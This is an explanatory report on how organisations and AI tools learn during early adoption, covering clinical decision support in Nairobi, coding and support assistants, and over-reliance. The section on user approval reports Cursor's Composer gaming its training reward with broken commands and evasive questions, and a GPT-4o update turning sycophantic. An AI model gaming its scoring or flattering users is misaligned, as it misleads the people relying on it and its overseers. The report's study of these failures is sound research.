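# How users and AI tools both learn over time, and the risk of over-reliance during early adoption

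## What does it mean for users and an AI tool to learn at the same time?

When an organisation adopts an AI tool, the tool and its users both change over the following months. Developers fix the tool's faults and release new versions, while users learn what it can do, how to direct it and when not to believe it. Economists treat both changes as kinds of learning. Psychologists who study how people work with machines worry that users will over-rely on the tool during this process, accepting its output even when it is wrong. Whether this risk is greatest just after adoption is disputed, although the tool still makes many mistakes then and its users cannot yet recognise them. The answer matters to anyone deciding how to train staff and how long to keep checking their work.

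### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship who diagnoses and prescribes independently. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the notes of the current visit to a large language model (a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes replies to instructions) and returned the model's comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The clinician was free to ignore them.

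In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from 258,106 visits and found that clinicians' use of an AI tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Clinicians learned, in part, which kind of advice to ask for. The longest kind ran to several paragraphs, and its share of AI-assisted visits fell from 22% in June to 9% in September as clinicians switched to a one-paragraph version. In interviews, they said that they were growing more confident in the tool and that they skipped it when a case looked familiar.

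The tool, meanwhile, was making some odd mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, all of which had received the tool's longest type of advice. In 50 visits, the model had invented something or misread the notes. It expanded "FGC", clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. More seriously, the advice in 115 visits (7.8%) could have harmed the patient, most often by recommending an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians fully adopted this potentially harmful advice in 25 of those visits and partly adopted it in 42, though follow-up found no patient who was harmed by it.

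Penda then rebuilt the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version and its trial, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and employs several of its authors. The new version checked the notes whenever a clinician moved on from an important field, without the clinician pressing a button. It then showed a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician could open, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians.

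New faults appeared in the tool. Its advice called for tests that the clinics could not do and for details of history that nobody at Penda routinely took. Replies slowed as more people used it at once, so advice came after clinicians had made their decisions. Penda rewrote the model's instructions, adjusted the thresholds for alerts and got the average reply down to under three seconds. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% afterwards. Nobody retrained the model in this time, so the tool "learned" only in the loose sense that people at Penda put what they had learned into the software around the model.

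The clinicians were slower to learn. At the start they left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as a comparison group of colleagues, for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. In March Penda began coaching clinicians individually, had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool's strengths and limits, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. The share of visits in which the first check came up red also fell, from 45% to 35%, but did not fall in the comparison group. The same software checked both groups, so if the alerts had merely become more lenient, the share would have dropped in both groups.

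It is less clear what the clinicians had learned. They may have been treating patients better, or writing fuller notes that triggered fewer alerts, and their notes did get longer. Independent physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the tool's group from March onwards, compared with a statistically insignificant 4.3% fewer in the first month. But these physicians, like the tool, could judge only from the notes, so fuller notes could also explain some of the difference.

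A randomised trial with 9,691 patients followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly: 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and the panel thought their decision unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those cases can have involved advice that the panel rated neutral or worse. The most common fault was therefore failing to make full use of good advice, well over a year after the first version arrived and with no special push for uptake during the trial.

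### Learning by doing and learning by using

Economists described gains of this kind long before AI. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Arrow (1962) added experience to the theory of economic growth, arguing that producers get more out of the same labour and equipment because they have done the work before. He drew partly on the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

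Twenty years later the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg pointed out that customers learn as well. *Learning by using* means gaining the skill and knowledge that come only from using a product. Rosenberg's best-known example is the jet engine. After a decade in service, an engine might cost only 30% as much to maintain as it did at first, because its users had come to understand it.

The airline's mechanics, though, were learning about an engine that stayed much the same. An AI tool can change while people are using it, without a new purchase and sometimes without notice. Penda's clinicians used two quite different versions in a year, and the second changed repeatedly in its first month. The American health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente had a similar experience when it tried out software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale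 use of ambient AI clinical documentation* reports that more than 1,000 physicians used the software over ten weeks and 63,000 patient encounters. Some reported that it left things out or made wrong assumptions, and the vendor quickly altered it while the pilot was still running. Such changes are good for the product, but they can make a user's knowledge of it out of date. A Penda clinician who had learned in February to dismiss requests for unavailable tests might have been dismissing rather better alerts in March.

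AI tools also fail in places where experience with people or machines gives little warning. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do some difficult tasks very well and fail at others that look simpler. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic reports that note-taking software it tested turned the drug name pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which no human note-taker would do. A supervisor can usually guess where a junior colleague will struggle, but similar guesses about a tool like this may be worthless until somebody has seen a good number of its mistakes.

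### Reliance, trust and how they go wrong

*Reliance* means acting on a tool's output, which an observer can see. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. After a yellow alert prompted her to check the heart, she heard a murmur and referred the child, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Her reliance on the alert was well placed. *Trust* is an attitude, which Njeri expressed when she said that the advice helps about half the time and is seldom wrong.

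Users can rate a tool's advice highly without relying on it much. In 2024, 99.5% of the ratings that Penda's clinicians gave to the tool's advice were favourable, yet in the record review by Agweyu and colleagues, the advice led to no change in the notes in 62% of visits. Some of those notes needed no change, but anyone judging by the ratings alone would still have expected much more reliance than there was.

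*Over-reliance* is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, or more often than its accuracy warrants. The clearest example at Penda is the 67 visits in which clinicians followed harmful advice. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring output that is right, as clinicians did with many of the sound red alerts in the 2025 trial. The same workforce can do both, as Penda's did. *Calibration* is how closely people's reliance on a tool matches its accuracy on the task at hand. A well-calibrated clinician in 2024 would have taken the tool's reminders about standard treatment seriously and checked its reading of local abbreviations every time.

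Over-reliance produces two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as prescribing an unsuitable medicine because the tool proposed it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Penda's incident reports include a positive test for a stomach infection that both the clinician and the software missed. This was an error of omission if the clinician would have looked more carefully without the tool, but an incident report can hardly establish that. There are many opportunities for such errors. The physicians who rated visits for Korom and colleagues found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of the visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green.

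The remaining terms name tendencies that might explain these mistakes:

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A clinician would show it by copying the tool's treatment plan without going back over the child's history.
- *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a tool that has usually been right. After weeks of sensible advice, a clinician might take the green tick as the end of the check.
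- *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better than the alternative. Somebody who saw the "FGC" blunder might wave away a well-founded red alert months later.

It is risky to infer a user's tendency to trust or distrust an AI tool from how they act. Some clinicians at Penda wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late to be useful. Others may never have seen it. In either case, the ignored alert could look like algorithm aversion.

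### What makes a period "early"

In the early period after adoption, the tool often makes mistakes on the work people give it, its users cannot predict where it will make them, and the organisation has no checks suited to those mistakes. At Penda these three conditions eased at different times, so the early period had no single end date. The lack of suitable checks is the easiest condition to overlook.

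Soon after the first version went live, Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. The outside physicians later found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits they reviewed. Chance doesn't explain the gap. If 7.8% of outputs had a fault, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty outputs only about three times in ten thousand. The two groups must have looked at different kinds of output or judged them by different standards. Either way, the audit reassured Penda more than the later review would have justified.

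During the second version's first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not yet show up reliably and nobody was recording acknowledgements. Penda then began measuring the share of visits left with an unresolved red alert, which closed much of this gap. But the measure detects only under-reliance, not over-reliance, because the score improves just as much when a clinician gives in to a mistaken red alert as when one heeds a correct alert.

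By the spring of 2025, clinicians were complaining about the tool much less often. The organisation could see who ignored it, but the routine figures still didn't show who followed it too readily.

### Two expectations about experience

One view is that over-reliance is a beginner's problem. New users have not yet seen the tool fail, so they have no reason to doubt one confident answer more than another. They learn where to look for errors from each mistake they catch, and should accept less wrong output after months of use. An organisation that believes this will train new users intensively and supervise them closely, then reduce its oversight.

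The opposite view is that over-reliance grows with familiarity. When a tool is right nineteen times in twenty, users who check its work usually find nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to stop checking. As the tool improves, they also get less practice at spotting errors, so they should miss a larger share of those that remain. If this view is correct, it is a mistake to relax the checks once users are comfortable, and a better tool may need them for longer than a bad one.

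Telling these apart requires repeatedly measuring how often the same people accept output known to be wrong, as they gain experience and as the tool improves. Penda's 67 adoptions of harmful advice are not enough, because they come from a single three-month window and a version of the tool that Penda has since replaced.

Learning probably depends heavily on *ground-truth feedback*, meaning that people find out soon after a decision whether the answer was correct. Without it, experience may teach very little. Figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits handled without the tool. Yet when Penda phoned those patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those it reached said they were not feeling better. Most people with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so a clinician who accepts bad advice will usually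 see the patient get well.

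## How does an AI tool improve as people use it?

Developers of AI tools also usually can't tell whether an output was correct, though they can see what users did with it. Use therefore improves a tool only if someone turns records of that use into training data and those records indicate how good the output was.

### Hagiu and Wright's model

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) gives the standard economic account, a model of two firms that improve their products with customer data. *Across-user learning* pools data from many customers to improve the product for all of them. For example, Google Maps predicts traffic better for everyone when more drivers use it. *Within-user learning* uses one customer's history to improve the product for that customer only, as when a smart thermostat learns a household's preferred temperatures.

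The 2020 working version by Hagiu and Wright models an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price in every period. A product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer, where *s* is its value without any customer data, *N* is the amount of past use, and the learning function *f* gives the value that this use has added. *N* counts all customers' use under across-user learning, but only this customer's use under within-user learning. In the basic version, *f* stops rising at some point because more customer data adds no further value.

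A firm with the worse product today can still win. It can sell below cost now to get data that will make its product better later. To find the winner, take the value that learning would add if a firm made every sale from now on, and average it over time with less weight on later periods:

*L* = (1 − δ) × [*f*(*N*) + δ*f*(*N* + 1) + δ²*f*(*N* + 2) + …]

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period relative to this one. The entrant wins if its *s* + *L* is at least as large as the incumbent's.

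Suppose the two products would be equally good without data. The incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10 to its product's value. The entrant has no data but has a better algorithm, so learning will add 4 to its product's value in each of the next four periods, for a total of 16. If δ is 0.9, *L* is 10 for the incumbent and about 12.4 for the entrant, so the entrant takes the market although its product starts out much worse. If δ is 0.7, the entrant's *L* drops to about 7.1 and the incumbent keeps its customers.

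When competing firms learn in the same way, the shape of the learning function, or how much a product improves as data accumulates, matters most. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, contrast thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat needs little data to learn a household's habits, so rivals soon caught up with Nest, the first smart thermostat. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving, but most of its value lies in the last few percentage points, which depend on rare events such as dust storms. A driver-assistance firm with far more data than its rivals therefore keeps its advantage for much longer, though rivals may still be able to buy similar data or copy visible improvements.

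Within-user learning has the same condition for winning but gives the firm a different advantage. Existing customers become reluctant to leave, while new customers gain nothing from the data the firm holds on existing ones. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, applies this to companies that use a customised language model. The model improves as employees use it, and the company loses those improvements if it changes supplier. A company could therefore have good reason to keep a tool that is no longer the best on the market.

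Two of the model's assumptions are not safe to make about the early period, which is a problem for anyone worried about over-reliance. The first is that customers know exactly how good each product is, so nobody accepts bad output by mistake. The second is that the learning function never falls, so more data cannot make a product worse.

### Logs of what users accept, edit and reject

The most plentiful data comes from people's ordinary use of a tool. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by continuing to type. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains on these responses. It uses reinforcement learning, in which developers score a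 model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. A suggestion with probability *p* of acceptance scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which equals *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs user responses to the same version that Cursor is training, so the company releases a new version and collects new data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

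The resulting September 2025 model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to read. The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. The signals include whether the model's edits are still in the code later and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can turn billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) into an updated version in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-ups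 fell by 3.13%. The signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of data, so a tool with a few hundred users could not use this method.

An organisation's own data may never enter this process. After GitHub trained its coding assistant, Copilot, on interactions from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, acceptance rates rose in several programming languages, though GitHub gives no figures. From 24 April 2026, it also trained on individual subscribers' interactions, including the suggestions they accepted or modified, unless they opted out. However, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts its Business and Enterprise plans. A firm on one of those plans benefits from what Copilot's developers learn from other users, but its own programmers' rejections of bad suggestions do not affect the model's training.

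### Ratings and expert corrections

Few users rate answers, though ratings seem a more direct signal. The chip company NVIDIA has an internal assistant that answers questions from a workforce of more than 30,000. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2,000 distinct questions a week and 495 thumbs-down ratings in the first three months. At that rate, fewer than 2% of questions drew a complaint. Users also rarely explained what was wrong, and some of those who did misidentified the problem. The users who give ratings are also a poor sample of all users. The NVIDIA team found that people are more likely to report a bad answer than to confirm a good one, whereas nearly all the ratings at Penda in 2024 were favourable.

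NVIDIA staff had to work out what each complaint meant. In 26 of the 495 cases, the software had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In about 3% of cases, it had reworded the question badly, such as by expanding "RESS" to "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The company then fine-tuned models for these two steps by training existing models further on a small set of relevant examples. The new routing model was about a tenth the size of the old one, kept accuracy at 96% and cut the delay by 70%. Rewording became 3.7% more accurate on test questions the team generated from the errors it had found. These repairs are useful, but the two faults together account for less than a tenth of the complaints.

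Experts can supply much more detailed corrections. At Airbnb, an assistant looks up company documents and drafts replies for customer-support staff. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 staff correct the assistant while they handled more than 5,000 real cases. For each case, staff compared two drafts, recorded whether they had used one and why, judged the documents the assistant had looked up, and pointed out any that were missing. Updating the assistant this way took weeks, down from three months when people annotated old records in spreadsheets.

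The assistant's correctness score rose from 0.851 to 0.882. Training on the older kind of annotation raised it to 0.868, so over half of the gain did not depend on correcting live cases. Live correction mattered most for gaps in the assistant's knowledge. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes on missing documents that staff made during a case, but only 63.9% of those made afterwards, presumably because people forget what they had to look up.

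### Stored memory

A tool can also improve without any change to the model. Copilot now stores facts about a codebase as it works, each with a reference to the supporting lines of code. If it finds the same version number in three files, it can record that the three must match and warn a newcomer who changes only one. Before using a stored fact, Copilot prompts the model to check the cited lines, because the code may have changed.

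GitHub (2026) tested this on real users by giving only some of them the memory. Developers with the memory merged 90% of the sets of changes Copilot proposed, compared with 83% for those without it. For Copilot's comments on other people's code, positive feedback rose only from 75% to 77%. Seven points is a large gain in merged changes for a feature that involves no retraining, although a merged change is not necessarily correct.

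The GitHub documentation distinguishes facts about a codebase, which everyone working on it can share, from one user's personal preferences. Only the preferences are within-user learning in Hagiu and Wright's sense. The facts are shared only within a team, and this may be the most valuable kind of learning for an employer because it captures local conventions that no general model could learn.

### Diminishing returns

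In all of these channels, the first corrections usually help far more than later ones. Suppose a tool's error rate falls with the fourth root of the number of corrections. Halving the error rate then takes sixteen times as many corrections, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. The table starts from an error rate of 20% at 1,000 corrections. Its last two columns show how long it would take to collect the corrections at the rate of Airbnb's pilot (about 440 cases a day, counting one correction per case) and at NVIDIA's rate of 495 thumbs-down a quarter.

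| Corrections | Error rate | At Airbnb's pace | At NVIDIA's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 2 working days | 6 months |
| 16,000 | 10% | 36 working days | 8 years |
| 256,000 | 5% | 582 working days | 129 years |

Reducing the error rate from 20% to 10% takes 15,000 further corrections. Reducing it from 10% to 5% takes another 240,000, so each of these later corrections lowers the error rate by about 1/32 as much, on average. The real exponent varies by task, and corrections of rare errors arrive more slowly than this smooth curve implies, because users can correct an error only after they encounter it.

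Users of such a tool would see it improve quickly at first and then seem to stall with one answer in twenty still wrong. A rival with 16,000 corrections would be only five percentage points behind a leader with 256,000. That gap hardly matters for drafting routine emails, but it might decide which tool a clinic buys for prescribing medicine.

### New models

A better underlying model can lower the error rate at every number of corrections. Halving the error rate this way would have the same effect as collecting sixteen times as much data. Developers' own figures suggest that new models have brought larger gains than user corrections, although none of these companies publishes figures that fully separate the two effects.

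The closest thing to one comes from Cursor. While live learning was producing its 2–3% improvements in Composer 1.5, the company was preparing a successor by other means. It started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on a large body of code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the new model solved 61.3% of the tasks in Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Surviving edits and solved tasks are different measures, so the gains can't be compared directly, but 2% more surviving edits seems a much smaller improvement than a 17-point rise in solved tasks. Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 on the same base model, and Cursor credits its gains to more training, harder simulated tasks and new training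 methods.

Usage also influenced these releases. The benchmark tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the company chose its simulated tasks to reflect the product's most common uses. Knowing what users want seems to have helped a good deal, even where their clicks did not train the model directly.

Airbnb's experiment allows a cleaner comparison, because Zhao and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same staff corrections. The corrections raised the helpfulness score of a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from 0.37 to 0.64. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.63 without the corrections and 0.64 with them. On this measure, choosing the larger model improved the score nearly as much as training the smaller one on the corrections. But the corrections did make the larger model better at citing the right company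 documents, raising its citation score from 0.105 to 0.122. That fits the idea that general skill comes with a better model while knowledge of an organisation has to come from inside it, though citation scores were low throughout.

### Why user approval is a flawed teacher

Most of these signals record whether somebody liked or kept an output, which is only loosely related to whether it was right. If Penda had trained its tool on acceptances, the 67 times users adopted harmful advice would have counted as successes. Over-reliant users give the least reliable feedback because they stop correcting the tool.

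Even experts' preferences can mislead. When Zhao and colleagues trained Airbnb's model only on drafts that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Restricting the training data to drafts that staff had also adopted raised the citation score to 0.137 but erased about two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. Staff apparently check a reply more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer than when they are only comparing it with another.

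A model can also learn to exploit gaps in how it is scored during training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty for failure. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the scoring. Both behaviors would have annoyed users, but neither would necessarily have led them to accept wrong output. That risk is greater when a model learns to please users.

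In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it more sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had periodically updated the model using reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the new update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

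The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Their response came partly from the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training, so it was poorly suited to exposing the fault.

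OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers, even if users seemed to prefer it.

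## What do users learn, and how long does it take?

Users have several things to learn about a tool. Changing what they know takes much longer than the day or so OpenAI needed to restore the older GPT‑4o.

### Four things to learn

One thing users learn is which tasks to hand over. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers who used AI for some of their work. One estimated that the tool had saved three hours on an unfamiliar kind of script. Another thought it had no chance of doing better than the person who maintains a very specialised piece of code.

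Users also have to learn how to instruct the tool, which is part of what researchers call AI interaction competence. They need to word requests well and provide background that the model doesn't have. One programmer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software, but found such background hard to supply.

Checking the output is a separate skill. Three-quarters of these programmers said they read every line the AI wrote, and all of them had to change some of it. They had worked on the same software for five years on average, so they could recognise code that didn't belong there. A newcomer might read every line and still miss the mistake.

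Users may take longest to learn how to rearrange work around the tool, including who drafts, who reviews, and whether a weekly meeting is still needed. They have to settle these questions with the people they work with.

Most studies of user learning measure speed, usage or satisfaction. All three can rise because people choose better tasks and write better instructions, even if they never get better at spotting errors. Speed can also rise because people have stopped checking the tool's output. A team that gets faster every month may therefore still be in the early adoption period, when over-reliance is a risk.

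### A simple learning curve

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, partly because people need time to learn to use it. They describe a user's progress with a standard formula. After *t* weeks, the user has reached this share of the eventual gain:

1 − exp(−*rt*)

Here exp(−*rt*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*rt*, and *r* is the learning rate. The formula is based on the idea that people learn a fixed proportion of what they have left to learn, so they improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

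Suppose *r* is 0.1 a week. The user gets half of the eventual gain when exp(−0.1*t*) falls to 0.5, which takes about 7 weeks. Reaching 90% takes 23 weeks. The user gets 9.5% of the eventual gain in the first week and about 1% in the 23rd.

Doubling *r* halves these times, so early differences between people can look alarming. After 7 weeks, someone with a rate of 0.2 has 75% of the gain and someone with a rate of 0.05 has 30%, although both will eventually reach the full gain. A manager who ranks staff at that point would mostly be comparing how fast they learn.

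Cho and colleagues do not estimate *r*, and 0.1 is only an illustration. A single rate is also unlikely to fit everything a user learns. People find out within minutes whether an instruction produced roughly what they wanted, but they may never find out that a plausible answer was wrong. So they probably learn to instruct a tool much faster than they learn to check its answers.

### Experienced users of Claude

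Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, examined whether its own customers get better at using them with experience. Its March 2026 *Economic Index report*, "Learning curves", draws on a sample of one million conversations from 5 to 12 February. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users.

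They might simply have brought easier requests, so the researchers compared people making the same narrow kind of request, such as analysing the finances of a specific company. The gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the comparison also accounted for the choice of model, the type of use and the country.

Longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work more often than newer users did, and less often handed over a whole task with a single instruction. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users would delegate more. If experience leads people to work this way, that is mildly good news about over-reliance, since people who ask for revisions have presumably read the first draft.

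Learning may not explain the whole gap. Early users chose to sign up early, and many may have been more technically skilled to begin with. Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. A conversation could easily count as a success if the user accepted a wrong answer and left satisfied, so the measure is nearly useless for detecting over-reliance.

The third problem is that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data, which could raise the average success rate even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of 100 new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 55%. If 40 of the less successful users leave within six months and nobody improves, the average among those who remain is 58.3%. That difference of more than 3 points is about as large as the one Anthropic found within the same task.

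### Customer-support agents

Following the same workers over time avoids some of these problems. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American software company. Mainly during the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company introduced an assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies. The assistant used an early GPT model, so the size of the gains is out of date, but few studies since have followed so many people learning for so long.

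Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. They got access after a three-hour online training session and had no further training. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who did not yet have it.

The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems per hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for agents without it.

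Productivity jumped in the first month, rose a little in the second and then stayed level. Much of this rapid gain may not be learning, because someone who pastes in a good reply gets faster immediately without learning anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason.

Outages of an AI assistant helped show whether customer support agents had learned from it or were faster only while using it. During the outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, agents worked without its suggestions. Those who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. After three months, agents handled chats faster even with the tool off. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, perhaps because they had seen how customers responded to the new phrasing. Outages were rare and the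 estimates are noisy, but the pattern suggests that agents were learning their job from the tool, and that this took months. The study was too short to show whether people eventually lose unaided skill.

Agents also came to rely on the assistant more. On average, they followed 38% of its suggestions. Agents with more than a year in the job started at 30% and those with less than three months at 37%, but both groups followed more suggestions over time and the gap closed within five months. The third of agents who were most sceptical at first started below 20%, and their rate rose by more than half.

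The sceptics may have increased their reliance because they found that the suggestions were good, which fits the weaker agents well. But the best agents increased their reliance just as quickly, although they gained little and some measures of their work got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been over-relying, accepting adequate replies because that was easier than writing better ones. The data cannot confirm this, since the economists did not measure how often agents accepted wrong suggestions. The study does show that reliance can grow for months among people who have little to gain from it.

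### What office workers changed and what they didn't

Customer-support agents do one kind of work, mostly alone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering a much wider range of jobs, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings that is separate from GitHub Copilot, the coding tool. The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024, and each firm kept its groups separate for six months. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft at the time.

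In the first weeks, 55% of workers with access to the tool used it at least once a week, but this settled at about 37% in the last two months. One worker in ten never tried it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or how they had worked before. The economists suspect that training or management explain the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

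Before the trial, the workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used it in at least half the weeks. They replied to about as many conversations as before. The saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial.

Time in meetings did not change, even though meetings were where people used Copilot most. The economists think this is because shortening a meeting requires colleagues to agree, whereas anyone can change how they read their own email. The typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. The half of the sample with more such colleagues did not change their meetings significantly more, but even in this group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. Six months seems to have been enough time to change personal habits but not shared ones.

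The trial recorded how long people spent on email, but not what the emails said. A worker who read Copilot's summary of a long exchange and skipped the messages would have saved time whether or not the summary was accurate. The 3.6 hours saved therefore don't show whether workers relied too much on Copilot, since some of that time may previously have gone to wasted effort and some to checking.

### METR's experiments with programmers

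People in both of these workplaces seemed to benefit almost immediately, but the programmers studied by Becker and colleagues did not. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran their trial between February and June 2025.

The 16 programmers proposed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects. The tasks took two hours on average. For each one, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

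Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

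Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for replies and reviewing the results. In Cursor, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's proposals and often spent a while on the ones they rejected.

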